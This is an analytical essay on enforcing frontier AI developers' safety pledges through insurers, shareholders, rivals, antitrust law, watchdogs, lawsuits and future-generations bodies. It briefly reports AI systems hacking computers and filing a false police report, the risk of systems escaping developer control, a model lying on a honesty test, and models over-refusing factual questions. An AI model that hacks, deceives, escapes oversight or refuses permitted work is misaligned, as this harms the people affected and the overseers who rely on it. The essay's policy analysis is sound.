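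Allen's four proposals, which CSIS published in September 2026, aim to create a robust American market in which insurance would be "an accelerator, not a brake" on AI adoption, which is a different goal from enforcing pledges. If insurers could verify what their customers run, they might favour developers with good safety records. But cheap and plentiful cover would also speed up adoption, and an insurer competing for that business might prefer not to ask difficult questions.

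### Shareholders

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. Investors can now sue if the company misleads them about safety. They generally have to show that a statement was false and important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They usually don't have to prove intent if the false statement was in the document used to sell the shares.

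The sums at stake in shareholder suits could be far larger than any penalty a state attorney general is likely to win. Anthropic's opening share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). A 5% fall from $2 trillion would cost investors $100 billion, although settlements usually recover only a small part of such losses.

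However, investors' losses are a poor measure of public danger. If a developer skips testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons and beats a rival to market, its shares may rise, leaving investors no losses to sue over. In 2022, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

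Candid warnings also protect a company. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so they would struggle to claim later that they weren't warned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* reported that the company also said it might delay or cancel a model for safety reasons and lose ground to competitors. That warning helps enforcement because it makes it harder for investors to sue the company for keeping its Seoul promise. But a company can mislead people by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened, as a federal appeals court held in a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet.

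*The State of AI* notes that disclosure rules assume the worst outcome is financial. It adds that if Anthropic played down the risk of extinction in its IPO filing, public statements by Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, would contradict it. An employee's published opinion could therefore become evidence in an investor's lawsuit. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors.

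Anthropic's shareholders have one more option because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, investors who together own $2 million of shares in a listed company of this kind can sue if the directors fail to balance the two. They don't have to wait for the share price to fall, but courts give directors wide discretion over the balance.

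## Rival developers

Frontier developers can spot a competitor's broken pledge more easily than most outsiders. Their engineers know how long a serious test for biological weapons risk takes, so they would suspect a rival that claimed to have finished one in an afternoon. Developers also have a commercial motive to complain, because a rival that skips tests saves money and can release its model sooner.

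A developer that catches a rival cheating can skip its own safety tests instead of complaining. A complaint may achieve nothing, while skipping the tests immediately removes the rival's advantage. Game theory gives a condition under which the fear of this response is enough to keep both companies complying.

### A repeated game between two developers

Suppose two developers have pledged to run expensive safety tests, and each decides whether to keep the pledge every time it trains a new generation of models. In each round, a developer earns:

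- T if it cheats while the other complies;
- R if both comply;
- P if both cheat.

A developer earns the most when it cheats on a safety commitment and its rival complies. It earns less when both comply, less still when both cheat, and the least when it complies and its rival cheats. If the two developers made this choice only once, both would cheat, although both would be better off if neither did.

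When the game is repeated, each developer can comply until it catches the other cheating, then cheat in every later round. A developer that cheats once immediately gains T − R. If its rival notices, which happens with probability q, the cheater earns P instead of R from the next round onwards.

Future losses count for less than present gains. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar earned one round later, so a developer with a d of 0.8 values that dollar at 80 cents. Losing R − P in every future round therefore costs (R − P) × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals (R − P) × d/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

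q × (R − P) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Dividing both sides by R − P gives the condition for mutual restraint:

**dq/(1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)**

A developer that plans to keep cheating until its rival notices faces the same condition. If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 1. The table shows how patient both developers must be in that case, and in one where T rises to 11 because a developer that cheats while its rival complies wins a commanding lead.

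| Chance that the rival detects a breach (q) | Minimum d if T = 5 | Minimum d if T = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The model leaves out false alarms, which could end cooperation even if nobody cheated. With more than two developers, the condition must hold for the least patient one.

The punishment is also bad for the public, which ends up with two companies skipping tests instead of one. A developer that sees this as a danger to itself has a lower P, which in the formula makes restraint easier to sustain. But its threat to retaliate is harder to believe, because retaliating would endanger the developer too.

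### Why AI developers may be impatient

The discount factor also depends on how likely the developer thinks another round is. If it sees a 30% chance each round that somebody will win the race outright, its d cannot be above 0.7. With the original payoffs and a one-in-four chance of detection, it would cheat.

It has become more plausible that the first company to automate its research could pull away for good, in which case the threat of retaliation two models later would mean little to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Investors add to the pressure to break commitments. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and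 Anton Leicht that the backers of billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns. However, frequent releases also let rivals retaliate sooner.

Breaches are also easy to hide, particularly in models that a company uses only internally. Amodei proposes that every developer give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic has started doing this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Both ideas would raise q in the model.

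### Criticism and cross-testing

Rivals can put pressure on a company that breaks a commitment without breaking it themselves. The easiest way is to criticise the company publicly. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both were speaking for themselves. Their employers might have found it awkward to make the same complaint, particularly OpenAI, which had released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report.

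In August xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a full safety framework. The criticism may have hastened the model card, but the framework was already six months past the Seoul deadline. According to Gallagher, who wrote for the Midas Project, the framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models.

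Testing a rival's model gives a critic firmer evidence. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as developing biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

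Each company published unflattering findings about a competitor, which few safety institutes could have done without risking their access to models. But the models tested were already on sale, and the results, like a safety institute's, could not show whether either company had kept its promises. The exercise also needed both companies' consent. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

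### Lawsuits by competitors

The US Lanham Act lets companies, but not consumers, sue over a rival's false advertising if it has damaged their sales or reputation. If a developer told business customers that outsiders had tested its model when none had, a competitor that lost contracts as a result might have a case. The competitor would have to show that the claim was advertising and that it influenced buyers. A suit over a promise made to ministers in Seoul would probably fail on both points.

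The best-known lawsuit between rivals relied on charity law. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, then left and later started xAI. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. OpenAI replied that he was trying to slow down a competitor. Suspicion of his motives grew in February 2025, when he led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI.

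Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal. The litigation made public internal emails, parts of Greg Brockman's diary and sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal in 2023. However, it was two attorneys general who negotiated the enforceable safety commitments that came out of OpenAI's restructuring.

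### Recruitment and lobbying

Amodei believes competition can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

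Amodei is hardly neutral, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two objections. Candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important it is. More seriously, Anthropic does most to raise other companies' standards when it leads, so the strategy also encourages everyone to build more powerful models faster.

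A developer can also lobby for a law that makes its rivals adopt what it already does. The law would cost the developer little, since it has already paid for the practice, and would remove the advantage of companies that have not. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which gave the whole industry a legal duty, but then kept its own duty light. Just before the law took effect, Gallagher reports, Anthropic published a separate, thinner safety framework to satisfy it and left its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy.

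### Clauses that depend on what competitors do

Several developers address their rivals' behaviour in their own pledges. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. But OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Google's framework says its measures would protect society only if all relevant companies provided similar protection.

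Anthropic included a similar clause in its 2024 policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety standards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. That is a reasonable argument for a flexible clause, since a company has a reason not to find a danger if it expects to lose its market by doing so.

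The main argument is about marginal risk, meaning the risk a company adds by removing its safeguards when a rival's model is already dangerous. Suppose a careless company releases a model that will help anyone build a biological weapon, creating a 1% annual chance of an attack. If a second company removes its own safeguards, the chance might rise only to 1.1%, because attackers can already use the first model. Keeping the safeguards would prevent little harm and might drive customers to the careless company.

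The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If two companies each run a 1% risk that their own model escapes, the combined risk is almost 2%, so one company's recklessness still adds danger when the other is reckless too. A clause that covers both kinds of danger therefore allows more loosening than the argument supports.

Such clauses also link the companies' pledges. One careless developer could give OpenAI grounds to loosen its safeguards, and OpenAI's change could then give Google grounds to loosen its own. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow this process, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept that promise. These clauses would be safer if an independent evaluator first had to confirm the rival's breach, and if they expired once the rival fixed the problem.

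### The proposals of November and December 2026

In late 2026 the leading developers began to propose limits that would bind all of them. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said that shared rules would stop cautious developers from falling behind, and that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

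OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results and admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

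Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's equivalent figures and an offer to collaborate. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also described drawbacks to using the measure as a limit. The measure misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and a cap on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead.

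In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier for such models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those models, particularly once a cap gives companies a reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

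OpenAI's proposal is still too vague to be a pledge that anyone could break. Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Anthropic's announcement on the same day was more concrete. It had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

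Anthropic's delay, like OpenAI's slowdown over Astra, sets the company back enough to be real evidence of restraint. Anthropic also announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, so investors could sue if the account proved false. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up part of the lost time. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the training run would otherwise have started in November.

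Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable ones, while Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of more than 60 days. This difference closely fits the repeated game, because a company can accept a longer wait if its competitors have to wait too.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two older industries promised to police themselves after an accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant with teams that include engineers borrowed from other operators. The institute rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, and an insurer owned by the operators considers them when setting premiums.

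The political scientist Joseph Rees described how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute, using inspectors from other companies, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and the top executives soon left. The institute's criticism carried much more weight once the regulator had shown that it would close a reactor.

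The chemical industry set up its programme, Responsible Care, after the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members of the main American trade association had to adopt its principles on health, safety and the environment. In its first decade the programme had no independent inspections and no real penalty for members that did nothing. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996 and found that members had not improved any faster. Companies with worse pollution records were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them look more responsible.

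Nuclear operators had inspectors who could see inside a plant and a regulator that could close it. They also had more to fear from each other's mistakes than AI developers do, because another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety improvements without losing customers.

AI developers compete even more directly than chemical companies did. Like nuclear operators, they may fear that a disaster at one company would harm them all, and Amodei has urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own failure. Embedded evaluators could do the work of the nuclear inspectors. But no American regulator can close a frontier laboratory, so a developer could ignore a bad report much as Peach Bottom's managers did before 1987.

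### The limits set by competition law

The closer rivals come to enforcing a limit on each other, the more their agreement resembles a cartel. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreeing to delay better products can harm customers as much as agreeing to raise prices. In 1969 the US government accused car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled by promising not to do so. Safety is not a general defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to avoid competing on price because cheap work would be dangerous.

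AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September that the plaintiffs accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had acknowledged that month that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

Developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern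 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

An antitrust exemption broad enough to allow a joint slowdown could also protect an agreement to keep out new competitors. It may also be unnecessary for much of the work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing test methods or incident reports should be relatively safe legally, provided that companies do not also exchange prices or release plans. An agreed cap on capability is much riskier, since its purpose is to hold back a product that customers want.

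Congress could avoid the problem by setting the cap itself, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. A developer can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did, but its competitors can carry on.

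## Campaign groups, watchdogs and journalists

Outside groups can criticise a developer without its consent and without the antitrust worries that limit its rivals. They contribute mainly by turning scattered information into a specific accusation and bringing it to someone with more power over the developer. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project compared two public OpenAI documents that few people would read side by side and made an accusation that a journalist could then ask OpenAI and California's attorney general about.

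Journalists also get companies to answer on the record. Google named Gemini 2.5 Pro's outside testers only after a reporter asked about the parliamentarians' letter.

### Tracking, grading and campaigning

Trackers such as the Midas Project compare what a company does with what it promised. The Midas Project publishes its findings on a dashboard called Watchtower. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project therefore asked whether Google had published any new evaluations.

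According to Gallagher, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further tests had shown the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on an unannounced frontier model that week. The inference is plausible, but it relies on timing and a test score because outsiders cannot see which model a company is running.

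Graders judge a company's conduct as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Staff collected evidence under 37 indicators, seven outside experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from a D to a D+, while xAI and DeepSeek had fallen from a D to an F.

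These grades do not measure whether a company has kept its pledges. The Seoul commitments are only one of the 37 indicators, and the experts chose their own weights. The scores also do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

Two indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised that called for a ban on superintelligence. If every area and indicator counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of a company's grade. That is too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but a company could fairly object to losing marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, also runs Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53.

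Campaigners try to make breaking a commitment unpopular. PauseAI UK did this by asking volunteers to email their MPs. Other campaigners protest in person. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that in November 2026 police arrested five people demonstrating against Anthropic's planned share sale. The sale still raised a record sum.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

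On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative (which campaigns for children's safety online), the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

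Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems;
- developing superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence that matches people at most mental tasks;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
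- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

California has no statute that bans the first two by name. But its Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over a business practice that breaks another law, and courts can find a practice unfair even when no other law forbids it. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, the theory California's attorney general used against OpenAI four days later.

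The plaintiffs' evidence is firmest on hacking. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to break into a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

For the larger dangers, they quote the companies' own leaders. A company cannot easily dismiss a danger as science fiction after its chief executive has warned of it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. SpaceX's Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

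Some of the quotations are weaker than others. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but added that there would be great companies in the meantime, which sounds like a joke. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta only acknowledged "safety concerns". A warning doesn't prove that the speaker's company is breaking the law. Executives who see their words quoted in a lawsuit may also say less next time.

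The plaintiffs want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the complaint. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. A judge would have to decide how to measure capability, which the developers dispute, and whether a company's "best system" includes models it has never released. If each company's limit were its own best model, the order would prevent Meta from catching up with OpenAI.

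In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for a freeze much harder to make. He argues that the plaintiffs equate incomplete understanding of AI with an inability to control it, although society permits aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty.

Bot Mutiny reported that, as of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. By early December, news outlets had reported no further steps in the case.

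The plaintiffs are asking for far more than any summit pledge requires. The Seoul commitments let a company build a more capable model if it keeps the risks below its own thresholds, while the proposed order would forbid the model even then. The case could still help enforce the pledges if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs' lawyers to demand internal test records.

### Have the plaintiffs lost money or property?

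Until a 2004 ballot measure, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Private plaintiffs now have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and a nonprofit cannot rely on its members' losses.

The four groups therefore cite their own staff time. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers from each company's models.

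The argument comes from a 2023 ruling by California's supreme court. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected to an insurer's policy of threatening doctors who referred patients outside its network. Its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating, advising doctors and writing to regulators. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023), the court unanimously held that this time counted as lost money or property, even though the staff were on fixed salaries, because the hours had economic value and the association would have spent at least some of them on other work. Ball, Billeci and Vogt, lawyers at Jones Day, wrote that the decision set the stage for a "seismic shift" in such litigation.

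Several parts of the ruling help the nonprofits. A plaintiff can sue over a tiny loss and needs no business dealings with the defendant. Public Citizen, founded in 1971, can also easily show that it did not invent its mission in order to sue.

But Evans said the group must be responding to a threat to a genuine mission it already had, and that money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count. She doubted that an isolated "brief stint of advocacy" would be enough. The doctors' association had been working on the problem for about two years when it sued. The nonprofits sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, so they will need records of earlier work, or of work since July unrelated to the case.

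Each group also has its own difficulty. The Heat Initiative has to explain how a risk of biological weapons threatens its work for children. Warning about AI is the Alliance for Secure AI's purpose, so the companies will ask what it would otherwise have been doing. The doctors' association faced a similar objection and won, because a group can lose time it would have spent on other parts of the same mission. All four groups must also connect their losses to each defendant, which may be harder with Meta than with OpenAI.

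Federal law, by contrast, has made it harder for organisations to sue. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors' groups to an abortion pill, writing that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". California's courts need not follow that decision, but Evans had relied partly on older federal cases that the decision narrowed.

The nonprofits will probably survive an early motion to dismiss for lack of standing, because judges generally accept a plaintiff's factual claims at that stage. They could still lose on standing later if their records contain too little evidence. Even the 2023 ruling found only that the doctors' association had enough evidence to go to trial.

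Lawyers can avoid much of this difficulty by representing someone who has already been hurt. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists suits against OpenAI on behalf of ChatGPT users and their families. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another case, in which an alleged stalking victim is using the same California law to demand that OpenAI stop providing therapy through ChatGPT. But the changes these plaintiffs seek mostly concern chatbots rather than tests for catastrophic risk.

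### Did the companies change anything?

The table covers five cases in which a company acted after outside pressure.

| Pressure | What happened next | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Vox exposes OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI released most former staff from them within days | Probably not so soon, though Altman said a revision had begun |
| Former staff and nonprofits ask two attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring, April 2025 | In May OpenAI said its nonprofit would stay in control | Possibly, since both officials were already reviewing the plan |
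| The Midas Project questions Google about Deep Think, February 2026 | Google mentioned extra tests, then published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | The model card, almost certainly; the statement about tests, probably not |
| The Future of Life Institute grades Meta, 2025–2026 | Meta published a fuller framework and its grade rose | Probably, because legal deadlines in the US and EU were approaching |
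| Four nonprofits sue, November 2026 | Anthropic announced a training delay 18 days later | Probably, since Amodei had called for slower development in September |

Besides attracting publicity, the two strongest cases involved people who had leverage over OpenAI. Vox's story mattered to employees the company needed to keep, and the restructuring letter went to officials who could block the plan. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

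Poor grades have had less effect. The index has come out four times since 2024, and the leading developers have still retreated from their promises to pause.

Timing alone can wrongly suggest that a lawsuit changed a company's behavior. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But it had put its largest planned training run on hold the month before.

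### Silence, donors and disagreement

Watchdogs need information about what a company does to compare with what it promised. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, and Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight had answered the previous one. Groups that grade companies can lower a company's score for not answering, but groups that track whether companies keep their promises may find no breach to report.

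Disclosure laws help campaign groups, watchdogs and journalists, but companies can challenge these laws. xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the legal groups behind the November suit, led 28 scholars and organisations in defending the law, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026).

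A few wealthy donors, some with ties to AI developers, provide much of the money for AI safety groups. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is among the field's largest funders, also invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, years before he founded xAI.

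These ties could make a group lenient towards one company or harsh towards its rivals. The institute's grades are some evidence against both suspicions, since its panel gave Anthropic only a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential disaster and gave xAI a failing grade overall. Public Citizen avoids the problem by refusing corporate money, but a watchdog without a large individual membership would find that difficult.

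Journalists have commercial ties too. Vox's parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after Vox exposed the exit agreements, and The New York Times has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023.

The groups also disagree about what they want. Gallagher argues for independent safety standards and checks, modelled on financial accounting, where a specialist body writes the rules and a regulator oversees that body. PauseAI wants frontier development to stop, and the four nonprofits want a court to freeze it. A developer that accepted outside audits might satisfy Gallagher and still face lawsuits from groups that want development halted, so it has less reason to compromise. The disagreement matters less for detecting breaches. PauseAI opposes the frontier development that the Seoul commitments regulate, yet it assembled one of the most detailed accusations that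 a company had broken them.

### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from its critics. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding or coordinating them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode's court brief supporting Musk's side raised fair questions about who was behind Encode.

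OpenAI's demands went beyond the questions about Musk that that reason would justify. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a subpoena that also sought his private communications about SB 53, then before the legislature. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate opponents of its lobbying. Encode objected to the request and did not hand over the messages. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

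Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former employees. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk was not paying him. A demand for such communications can discourage people inside a company from talking to a watchdog, even if a court later narrows it. Johnston also said the dispute had made it very hard for the Midas Project to buy insurance, which a small group needs if it regularly accuses rich companies of breaking their word.

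## Institutions that represent future generations

People not yet born cannot vote, organise or sue for themselves, so a few countries have appointed an official or a committee to act for them, with public money and some legal powers. Campaign groups can also claim to speak for future generations, but ministers are free to ignore them. An official or committee whose job is to worry about the distant future also has a motive that most voters lack.

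### Four designs

The table sorts these bodies by how much power they have. The last column applies each design to the plan ministers made in Seoul to draft thresholds for severe AI risks.

| Design | How it works | Example | What it could have done about the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Studies long-term questions and reports to the legislature or government | Finland's Committee for the Future | Published its own view of where the thresholds should be |
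| Review with a duty to respond | Investigates public bodies, which must follow its recommendations or explain why not | The Welsh commissioner | Asked ministers for their draft and obliged them to answer publicly |
| Power to delay or go to court | Holds up bills or takes part in lawsuits | Israel's commission and Hungary's original ombudsman | Held up an AI bill until it had seen the draft |
| Seats or votes in the legislature | Some legislators sit on behalf of future people | None | Voted against the government's AI budget |

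The last design has only been proposed. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested in 1996 that members of environmental groups could elect a few legislators as proxies for future voters. Kristian Skagen Ekeli's milder proposal would let a third of legislators postpone a bill until after the next election if they believed it could seriously harm future people.

### Finland and Wales

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs. Once every electoral term the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It seldom handles bills, and it is hard to name a law it changed. Its main contribution is to make each government discuss the long term with MPs from other parties.

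The Welsh commissioner has more power. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that the 2015 Act requires 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, to set objectives that serve seven national goals. Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The commissioner's strongest power is the "section 20 review", an investigation of how well a public body protects future generations' ability to meet their needs. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason to refuse.

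The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, completed two such reviews. One covered public procurement. In March 2026 the Welsh Government called the commissioner's work a leading factor in a 2023 duty on public bodies to buy responsibly (Senedd, *WQ98173*, 2026). This is the best evidence that a review can lead to a law, though it comes from a minister whose government funds the commissioner's office.

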